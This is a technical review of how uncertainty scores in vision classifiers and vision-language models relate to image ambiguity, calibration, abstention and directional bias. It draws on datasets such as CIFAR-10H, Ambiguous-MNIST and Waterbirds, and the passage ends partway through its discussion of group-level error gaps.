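# Does predictive uncertainty in vision models signal reliability or bias when images are ambiguous?

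## Uncertainty, ambiguity, abstention and bias

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several categories, and most classifiers also give each category a probability. Engineers use these probabilities to decide how far to trust an answer. For example, a system might act on its high-probability answers and pass the rest to a person. Whether this is wise depends on what the probabilities reflect, which is hardest to tell when the picture is ambiguous.

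*When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) describes two people in front of an electrical outlet that looks like a face. The first sees a face at once, but the second sees a wall socket until the first traces two eyes and a mouth. Psychologists call this effect face pareidolia, the perception of faces in objects that have none. A model given a photograph of the outlet might have to choose which of five things the pattern resembles (Human, Animal, Cartoon, Alien or Other) and answer Human with a probability of 0.9. We couldn't tell from that probability alone whether nine in ten people would give the same answer, or whether the model answers Human at 0.9 for anything with two dots above a line.

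### How a model arrives at a probability

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer that computes one raw score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual reading, in which the category with the largest probability is the model's answer and that probability is its confidence. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the softmax assigns all of the probability to the available categories even when an image fits none of them.

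CLIP computes its probabilities differently. It is a contrastive vision-language model (VLM), which matches images to texts. One network turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for each candidate text supplied by the user, such as "a human face" or "a cartoon face". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each text (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way), scales the similarities and applies a softmax. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the scaling as multiplication by 100, which magnifies small differences. If the outlet has a similarity of 0.25 with the Human text and 0.23 with each of the other four, Human receives a probability of 0.65. If the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.02, Human receives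 0.93. The wording of the candidate texts can therefore affect the measured uncertainty, since a change of a few hundredths in similarity can turn an uncertain answer into a confident one.

LLaVA, the generative VLM introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the instruction and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) takes the probability of the top-ranked token as the model's confidence in that token. When the reply is one word from a fixed list, this comes close to a classifier's output. In free text, however, phrases such as "a person" and "a human face" can split the probability that a classifier would give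 to a single category. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) make this point in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, noting that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. A generative VLM can also write that it is "90% sure", but this is itself generated text and need not match any of the underlying probabilities.

### Entropy

The probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers for one image form its predictive distribution. Confidence uses only the largest of them. Entropy uses them all:

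H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum is over the categories c, and entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely. Here are three distributions over the five categories.

| Predictive distribution | Entropy (nats) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every category | 1.61 | a tie |
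| 0.9 on Human, 0.025 on each other category | 0.46 | Human |
| 0.4 on Human, 0.15 on each other category | 1.50 | Human |

The last distribution has almost the maximum entropy possible for five categories, but the model still answers Human because 0.4 is larger than 0.15. The model abstains only if a further rule turns high entropy into a refusal. Without such a rule, a user who sees only the label cannot tell the third answer from the second.

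Entropy and confidence can also rank pictures differently by uncertainty. A distribution with 0.5 on Human and 0.5 on Cartoon has an entropy of 0.69, while one with 0.6 on Human and 0.1 on each of the other four classes has an entropy of 1.23. The second has both higher confidence and higher entropy, so a system that can refuse only one of these pictures will refuse the first if it uses confidence and the second if it uses entropy.

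Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list symmetry as an attractive property of entropy, meaning that its value stays the same when the categories are swapped. Entropy is 0.46 whether a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Human or to Other. This is appropriate for a measure of spread, but it also means that entropy does not show which answer a model favours.

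### Doubt from the image and doubt from the model

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, and no amount of extra training data would reduce it. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a coin flip, where the best possible prediction assigns equal probability to heads and tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data would in principle reduce it. The entropy of a single predictive distribution rises with both kinds of uncertainty.

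To pull them apart, researchers use an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task. (A cheaper substitute runs one network many times with random parts switched off.) They average the members' distributions and split the entropy of the average:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The first term on the right, the expected entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty and measures how much the members differ.

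Suppose an ensemble has two members that classify an image as Human or Cartoon. If each member gives both categories a probability of 0.5, the average prediction is also an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. Each member's own entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If instead one member gives Human a probability of 1 and the other gives Cartoon a probability of 1, the average and its entropy are the same, but each member's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. An ambiguous image should produce the first pattern. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, for which predictive entropy is high and mutual information is low.

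Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the split but dispute its interpretation. If an ensemble's members are spread evenly over every probability of Human from 0 to 1, many statisticians would take that to represent complete ignorance. Yet the ensemble's mutual information is only 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 for two members that are certain of opposite answers. They also argue that the aleatoric estimate cannot be cleanly separated from the model's ignorance, because the members that supply it have learned imperfectly. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the features used.

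Suppose every ensemble member gives the outlet a 0.9 probability of being Human. The entropy of the average prediction and the expected entropy are then both 0.46, so the mutual information is zero. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so when predictive entropy is low, both expected entropy and mutual information must be low. Neither measure reveals an error that all the members share with the same high confidence.

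### Calibration

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are correct with frequency p. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To test this on a finite sample, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size.

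A model can be well calibrated even if it is poor at telling classes apart. If half the pictures in a set show human faces, a model that gives every picture a 0.5 probability of showing a human face is calibrated, but its predictions don't help a user identify which pictures show human faces.

A "correct" prediction is harder to define for an ambiguous image. One option is to treat a single label as the truth. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) instead uses a true probability distribution for each input, which for an image can be the distribution of labels that human annotators might give. If 60 people in 100 would label the outlet Human and 40 would label it Cartoon, the ideal prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67. A model that learned to give Human a probability of 0.99 would make a worse prediction with lower entropy.

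### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier paired with a selection function that either passes on its answer or replaces it with "don't know". In the common version, the selection function abstains when confidence falls below a threshold. Entropy can be used instead, with the function abstaining when entropy is above a threshold.

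Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. For example, a classifier might label ten pictures with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. It is wrong on the one at 0.95 and on the last three.

| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
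| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.65 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a good score, risk falls steadily as coverage shrinks. Here risk rises when the threshold increases from 0.65 to 0.90, because the stricter threshold rejects three correct answers and keeps the confident mistake.

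Selecting inputs with a threshold depends only on the order of their scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that a score here has to rank inputs but need not be a true probability. Halving every confidence would badly distort a model's calibration but would not change its risk-coverage curve. Conversely, the calibrated model that always answers with confidence 0.5 does not rank its inputs, so no threshold can separate its correct answers from its errors. Calibration error and the summary metrics for ranking errors therefore measure different properties.

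*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual ways to choose the threshold. Designers either set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm takes the first approach. Given labelled examples and a target risk, it picks a threshold that keeps the true risk below the target with high probability. This guarantee assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive, so a guarantee obtained on ordinary portraits does not extend to images of outlets.

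Some generative VLMs can also abstain without a threshold by answering "unknown". This behaviour depends on the prompt and training, and it may not match the model's token probabilities.

### Ambiguous, degraded and out-of-scope images

The outlet photograph is ambiguous because it supports two readings, and people disagree about it even when it is sharp and well lit. A better photograph of the outlet would look just as much like a face. Degraded images are a different problem. A face photographed in the dark or blurred by a moving camera belonged to a definite person, but the pixels no longer show it clearly. A better photograph would show who it was.

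An out-of-scope image may be clear. If a model must classify a picture of a bicycle as Human, Animal, Cartoon or Alien, every available answer is wrong. Adding Other to the list brings the bicycle into scope, so scope depends as much on the answer options as on the image.

The best response differs in each case. For the ambiguous image, a model should spread its probability over the interpretations people find in it, and it may reasonably name the most probable one. For the dark photograph, it should abstain or ask for another. It should reject the question about the bicycle. A single entropy threshold produces the same refusal in every case, and only if entropy is high. Entropy can be low even for meaningless images. Smith and Gal discuss "fooling images", patterns far from the training data that classifiers nonetheless assign to a category with low entropy. The kinds of image also do not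 correspond neatly to the two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty from blur is irreducible for a model that has only the blurred file, but it disappears once someone supplies a second photograph.

### Directional bias

Directional bias is a systematic tendency for a model's errors to favour one answer. For example, two models might each misclassify 40 of 100 face-like patterns that annotators labelled Cartoon, with the same confidence. The first model's errors are split evenly, with ten each on Human, Animal, Alien and Other, while all 40 of the second model's errors are Human. The two models have the same error rate and calibration error, and the same entropies if their predictive distributions have the same shape, but only the second has a directional bias. Each of its 40 errors is an over-call, a positive answer for a category on an input that annotators placed outside it.

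Calculating entropy requires only the probabilities in one predictive distribution, while measuring directional bias requires many answers and their reference labels. A model's predictions can therefore have high or low entropy, with or without directional bias.

| | Low directional bias | High directional bias |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Confident answers that are mostly right or whose errors scatter; or a detector that reliably ignores the pattern | Human at 0.9 on picture after picture |
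| High uncertainty | Spread-out distributions whose leading answer varies from picture to picture | Human at 0.4, and 0.15 on everything else, on picture after picture |

Chen and colleagues, who compare entropy with wrong "Human" answers on pareidolia images, also treat uncertainty and bias as separate dimensions. Low bias in this table does not imply accuracy, because a detector that never responds would have no over-calls but would miss every real face.

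Abstention helps with only one of the two kinds of bias. A confidence threshold of 0.5 stops every over-call in the bottom right cell, where confidence is 0.4, but lets through every over-call at 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.85 as a precaution still lets those through and removes less confident answers, including correct ones, so over-calls make up a larger share of the answers that remain.

Calibration does not rule this out either, because it is averaged over all the model's inputs. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 900 are on ordinary photographs and 100 are on face-like objects. It gets 880 of the ordinary photographs right. It gets 20 of the face-like objects right and answers Human on the other 80. With 900 of 1,000 answers correct, the model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level, and its selective risk is 10%. But its error rate on the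 face-like objects is 80%, and all of those errors are in the same direction. The model is still calibrated on average because its accuracy on ordinary photographs, about 98%, is high enough above 90% to offset these errors.

A stricter standard, multi-calibration, requires calibration within groups as well as overall. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) connects it with work on fairness and observes that the choice of groups is independent of the notion of calibration. The evaluator therefore has to choose the groups, and has to suspect that face-like objects are worth checking as one. *Beyond calibration* (2022) studies the grouping loss, the part of a model's error that comes from giving the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ. Calibration error does not include this loss, which can remain when nobody has picked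 out the right group. *Experts Don't Cheat* adds that researchers can put a lower bound on the grouping loss but have difficulty putting an upper bound on it, so it is easier to show that a calibrated model makes this kind of error than to show that it does not.

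## Ambiguous digits and photographs: does entropy follow human disagreement?

To test whether a model's entropy rises on ambiguous images, researchers need a measure of ambiguity that does not come from the model, and they usually get it from people. If many people label the same picture, the entropy of their votes across the categories measures their disagreement. A model whose uncertainty follows ambiguity should have high entropy on pictures people disagree about and low entropy on the rest.

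### CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square and officially labelled with one of ten categories, such as cat, deer, ship or truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected many more labels for the 10,000 test images. They paid 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to choose one of the ten categories for each of 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these. That left 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 per image, with an average of about 51. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of votes each category received for each image.

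The workers disagreed for several reasons. People label sharp pictures of distinct objects too consistently to reveal much, so Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes labels vary. Many of the contested images are therefore degraded rather than ambiguous. The researchers also asked workers to be both fast and accurate, so some stray votes are probably mistakes.

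To compare a classifier with the workers, Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy:

−Σ p_human(c) ln p_model(c)

The sum is over the categories c, and the result is averaged over images. Cross-entropy is high when a model gives a low probability to a category that many people chose. Its minimum is the entropy of the human votes, which a model reaches only by matching their distribution exactly.

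The researchers took eight convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each with one label, and measured the cross-entropy between the networks' predictions and the human votes. They then trained the networks further on the human votes for nine-tenths of the CIFAR-10H images and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every image had been tested. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the official single labels. Here are the results for four of the networks.

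| Network | Before further training | After further training on single labels | After further training on human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The extra images account for less than half of the improvement in every row, and for very little of it in DenseNet and PyramidNet; the human distributions account for the rest. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) puts the average entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes at 7.5% of the maximum for ten categories, or about 0.17 nats. PyramidNet's excess over that minimum therefore fell from about 0.37 to about 0.11.

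Peterson and colleagues also trained the same four networks on a simpler target, one average distribution per category, so that every cat image had the same small share of dog. This gave cross-entropies between 0.36 and 0.44. Category averages therefore capture much of the pattern, but the networks trained on per-image human distributions also learned which particular cats look like dogs. Averaging the predictions of all eight original networks gave 0.41, closer to people than any one of them but further than the networks trained on per-image human distributions.

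A network's accuracy was a poor predictor of how closely it matched the human votes. Shake-Shake, the state-of-the-art network among the eight, was not among the three closest. Training on human distributions did not reduce accuracy, and it made networks much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right. So these networks could represent human disagreement, but they had not learned to do so from ordinary training on single labels.

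### Comparisons from 2026

Cross-entropy doesn't show whether a model is more uncertain on the images people disagree about. A model that is overconfident on every image could still rank them correctly by uncertainty. To test the ranking directly, Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) on CIFAR-10 and compared the entropy of each network's predictions with the entropy of the human votes in CIFAR-10H. They repeated the test on FER+, a set of small greyscale face photographs in which up to ten people assigned each face one of eight expressions, such as fear, surprise or contempt.

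Their measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For single networks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised it only to 0.36 and 0.57. Disagreement among the networks' chosen labels had lower correlations than this average, at 0.32 and 0.42. One reason is that all eight networks chose the same label on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, so the disagreement score was zero for most of them.

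Singh and Pakrashi found that all eight networks agreed on a label while people divided for 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of FER+ images. But they count people as divided if even one vote differs, which on CIFAR-10H can mean one dissenter in 51. They report that most of the divided CIFAR-10H images have a vote entropy well below the average, which, with about 51 votes per image, allows at most two dissenters. Many of these images are hardly ambiguous, and a confident model is right to treat them as clear. The FER+ figure is better evidence of a mismatch, because one dissenter in ten is a larger share and the average vote entropy there is about 25% of the maximum.

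In the same counts, agreement among the networks was a weak sign that people agreed, but a fairly good sign that the networks had found the majority answer. On CIFAR-10H, the networks agreed on 5,044 images that divided people, and they were wrong on only eight of these. On FER+, they agreed on 1,195 such images and were wrong on 103, or 9%. Of the 1,376 FER+ faces that divided both people and networks, most networks were wrong on 497, or 36%.

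On each of those 103 faces, all eight networks chose the same wrong expression. Singh and Pakrashi do not break these errors down by expression. If most of the errors were contemptuous or sad faces labeled neutral, the networks would share a bias toward neutral that neither their confidence nor their agreement would reveal.

Singh and Pakrashi then kept only the images on which the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95, which was 84.0% of CIFAR-10H and 49.1% of FER+. Average vote entropy, as a share of the maximum, was 0.057 among the retained CIFAR-10H images, compared with 0.075 overall. On FER+ it was 0.156, compared with 0.247. They conclude that most of the images people found ambiguous end up above the threshold. But multiplying these averages by coverage puts about 64% of the total vote entropy above the threshold on CIFAR-10H and only about 31% on FER+. On FER+, the threshold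 therefore removes most of the disagreement about expressions, but it also excludes about half the faces.

It is unclear why the match is better on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi point to the training labels, which are majority votes on FER+ but not on CIFAR-10. A majority vote hides the split on any one image, so a face that seven people call surprised and three call fearful is labelled "surprise". A network can still learn about the split if similar faces are sometimes labelled "fear". But FER+ also has far more disagreement, fewer votes per image and lower accuracy, and the comparison cannot separate these differences from the effect of the labels.

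Human votes can also improve calibration after training. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses half of CIFAR-10H to adjust the confidence of trained classifiers and the other half to evaluate them. For a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy, methods that calibrate to the single voted label leave a calibration error of 4–5%, measured against the distribution of human votes. Methods that take ambiguity into account reduce the error to below 2%. Because this error is an average, it does not show whether the model identifies the contested images.

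### Ambiguous-MNIST and unfamiliar images

Entropy can also be high for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a set of ambiguous digits to show how a classifier's entropy confuses ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are mostly easy to read, and made new digits in four steps:

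1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short vectors and reconstructs them, encoded two MNIST digits. The researchers combined the two vectors and decoded the result into an image between the two digits, for example part 4 and part 9.
2. An ensemble of MNIST classifiers gave the image a distribution over the ten digits, and the researchers drew several labels from it.
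3. They removed images on which the ensemble had high mutual information, meaning that its members disagreed, because these were often junk that resembled no digit.
4. They balanced the remaining images across digits and levels of entropy, so that the set covered a wide range of ambiguity.

The result, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Mixed in equal parts with ordinary MNIST, it forms Dirty-MNIST.

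An image in Ambiguous-MNIST counts as ambiguous if the members of an ensemble agreed in giving it high entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues then trained new networks, which also had high entropy on the ambiguous digits whatever their architecture. This shows that the ambiguity was not specific to the original ensemble, but it cannot show that entropy follows human disagreement, because both the images and the labels came from networks, with no human votes. The dataset is more useful for testing whether a score separates ambiguous digits from images of something else.

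A classifier learns to have high entropy on an ambiguous digit when similar training images have conflicting labels. If those images are labeled 4 half the time and 9 half the time, the network minimizes its training loss by giving each digit a probability of 0.5. Training on digits doesn't determine the network's output for a photograph of a shoe. Networks trained on the same digits extrapolate differently, so one might assign nearly all its probability to 7 while another spreads it over several digits. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the entropy for an unfamiliar image could be anywhere from low to high.

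They also prove that an ensemble that detects unfamiliar images well must contain networks that do not. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 for both an unfamiliar shoe and an ambiguous digit. The members agree on the digit, so its mutual information is zero, but they disagree on the shoe, so its mutual information is 0.60. Subtracting mutual information from predictive entropy gives the members' average entropy, which is 0.69 for the digit and 0.09 for the shoe. At least one member must therefore have lower entropy on the shoe than on the digit. A developer who trains only one network cannot know in advance whether it will behave like that member.

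Their alternative, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, keeps entropy for ambiguity and adds a separate score for unfamiliarity. Before its final layer, a classifier turns each image into a vector of features. After training, the researchers compute the mean and covariance of the vectors in each category and fit a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each. For a new image with features z, they calculate the density

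q(z) = Σ q(z | c) q(c)

where q(c) is the share of training images in category c. The density is high when the features lie near those of training images. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar, and the system then disregards the classifier's probabilities. If the density is high, entropy separates ambiguous images from clear ones. Density cannot do this second job, because clear and ambiguous digits both lie near the training data and their densities overlap.

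The method fails if the network gives a shoe the same features as a digit, a problem called feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues use a network with residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can magnify a change. Together these are meant to keep the features of different images apart without letting small changes in an image move its features far.

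They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested how well each uncertainty score separated Dirty-MNIST digits from clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clothing image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen digit. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

| Network | AUROC using entropy | AUROC using feature density |
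|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23 | 71.41 |
| VGG-16 | 84.04 | 89.01 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.01 | 99.91 |

Entropy separated the clothing from the digits much better than chance, but its values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits. Density separated the two sets almost perfectly in the network designed for it, but did worse than entropy in LeNet.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty also hurt active learning, where a score selects the images that people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues tested each method on a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network that selected images by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, whereas one that selected them by entropy never got above about 50%. Selecting by entropy favours ambiguous digits, which are less useful for learning than unfamiliar clear ones.

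Density had a smaller advantage over entropy on photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures of house numbers, AUROC was 94.4 with entropy and 97.9 with density. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that curated collections contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy there usually means that an image is unfamiliar. They also ran a harder test on networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, using images from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside those categories. Entropy did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 50 for both residual networks, and density reached only 59 for one and 63 for the other. The near-perfect result on digits is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on varied photographs.

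### Do aleatoric and epistemic scores separate?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce a range of predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so their uncertainty can be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The two parts rose and fell together, which would be unlikely if they measured different things. On ImageNet, their rank correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

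Mucsányi and colleagues accept that the data explain some of the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a model also has less experience of them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be high. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, they compared human disagreement with the models' epistemic scores, using a different decomposition, and found that it was at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary classifier and a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centres of the training categories. It is therefore possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty on these data much better than the decomposition does.

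Like this low-correlation pair, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty combines entropy with a measure of position in feature space, but it came last in the benchmark's test for unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 67.5. The test images were ImageNet photographs corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. A corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so this tests sensitivity to degradation more than recognition of new kinds of object, unlike the comparison of digits with clothing. The Mahalanobis method came first, but it had been tuned on corruptions of exactly this strength, following its developers' procedure, and its lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruption one level stronger.

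They also compared the scores with human disagreement, using ImageNet images that several annotators had relabelled. Almost all the methods had rank correlations with the annotators' entropy between 0.37 and 0.46. A correlation of 1 was impossible because many images had tied values, and nobody knows the highest possible figure. The Mahalanobis score had no correlation with human disagreement, which is consistent with its being intended only to detect unfamiliar images. None of the more elaborate methods did clearly better than the rest, and the range is close to what Singh and Pakrashi later found with plain entropy on other data.

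These networks were trained to convergence on a large dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty might behave differently when data are scarce, and cite a 2024 follow-up by de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro that tests this by shrinking the training set. The correlations of 0.78 and above are therefore evidence only about well-trained networks. They still support Wimmer and colleagues' theoretical objection that the aleatoric term cannot be cleanly separated from epistemic uncertainty.

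The methods predicted the model's own errors much better than they predicted human disagreement. Most came within 0.014 of the ordinary classifier's AUROC at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones, and Mucsányi and colleagues describe performance on abstention as close to saturated. An uncertainty score can therefore be good enough for deciding when to abstain and still correlate only moderately with human disagreement.

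### ViLU: predicting correctness directly

If the purpose is to catch errors, a developer can train a separate network to predict them. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models that choose among candidate texts. Its predictor takes the vector for the image, the vector for the text the model chose, and a third vector that combines the candidate texts according to their relevance to the image. The third vector lets the predictor account for the alternatives, so that "cat" can be a safer answer when the other options are vehicles than when they are lynx and puma. The predictor needs only these vectors, not access to the model's internals.

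It learns from examples in which the model's answer was either correct (t = 1) or incorrect (t = 0), and it outputs a score s between 0 and 1. The loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy, which can be written as

−t ln s − w(1 − t) ln(1 − s)

where w sets how heavily incorrect answers count. Weighting of this kind stops the more common outcome, usually a correct answer, from dominating training. Lafon and colleagues report significant gains over earlier methods of failure prediction across diverse datasets.

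The way the dataset's single label was chosen affects what such a predictor can learn about ambiguity. Suppose a model answers Human for many outlets like the one that 60 people in 100 would label Human and 40 would label Cartoon. If each outlet's label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the answer is correct 60% of the time. The score that minimizes the loss is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4w), which is 0.6 when w is 1 and 0.27 when w is 4. When w is not 1, the score is no longer the probability of being correct, but more contested images still get lower scores than less contested ones.

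If each label is instead a majority vote, the training data no longer contain the disagreement. The answer Human is correct every time, and the best score is 1, the same as for an ordinary portrait. On CIFAR-10H, people disagreed on 5,036 images that all eight of Singh and Pakrashi's networks labeled correctly. A perfect predictor of correctness would give all of these images a high score, however the votes were split. Even with labels from single annotators, the score reflects only how often the chosen answer is correct. It is the same whether the other 40 people all say Cartoon or divide evenly among Cartoon, Animal, Alien and Other.

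A correctness predictor has one advantage over entropy in handling directional bias. ViLU's predictor receives the chosen text as an input, so it could in principle learn that Human is often wrong on face-like objects while Cartoon is usually right, and lower its score only for Human. It could learn this only if its training data included such objects, with labels that count Human as an error.

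## Minority groups: when abstaining on low confidence widens error gaps

Images like the outlet are rare in most training sets, so a model has little chance to learn that its usual answer fails on them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created a similar shortage on purpose. They pasted photographed birds onto pictures of land or water, and a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds in the training set appear against their usual background. *SAGE* (2026) gives the counts for this dataset, called Waterbirds:

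| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious cue, because it correlates with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. They treat each combination of bird and background as a group, and the two rare combinations are the minority groups.

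### How a shortcut produces confident errors

Training lowers the average loss, and a network can lower the loss on most of these images by using the background. Suppose a trained network's waterbird logit minus its landbird logit is the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. Water adds 3, land subtracts 3, and a typical waterbird adds only 1.

| Image | Bird | Background | Sum | Answer and confidence |
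|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical waterbird on water | +1 | +3 | +4 | Waterbird, 0.98 (right) |
| Typical waterbird on land | +1 | −3 | −2 | Landbird, 0.88 (wrong) |
| Very distinctive waterbird on land | +3.5 | −3 | +0.5 | Waterbird, 0.62 (right) |

At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the network's wrong answer in the second row is accepted, while its correct answer in the third is rejected. The network classifies a waterbird on land correctly only when the evidence from the bird outweighs the opposing evidence from the background, and the sum of the two is then usually small. Higher confidence is therefore associated with error in this group.

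The same problem affects active learning. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a classifier that has learned a spurious feature and is highly confident across a large region where its predictions are wrong. Selecting images by uncertainty would therefore miss the ones that could correct the classifier.

### Accuracy in each group as coverage falls

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested what abstention does to groups in five datasets, of which three contain images:

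- Waterbirds.
- CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious cue is gender. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- CheXpert-device, a set of chest X-rays. The task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the cue is a support device such as the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. The researchers selected training images so that device and diagnosis matched in 90% of them. Patients with fluid but no device make up 5,467 of 112,100 training images. They are also the patients who matter most clinically, because they may not have had treatment.

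The researchers trained standard networks to minimize average loss, without group labels. They then raised a threshold on softmax confidence and calculated accuracy and coverage in each group. All three image tasks have two classes, so entropy ranks the images in the same order as confidence, and an entropy threshold would give the same results.

Sagawa and colleagues had already measured the accuracy of such networks without abstention. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group. The networks classified nearly all the training images correctly, including those in minority groups, so the gap appeared only on new images.

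Jones and colleagues saw average accuracy rise on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell, so the more confident the network was about an image in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds and the X-rays, worst-group accuracy first rose a little and then fell. Abstention helped every group in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, but not equally. At 50% coverage, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

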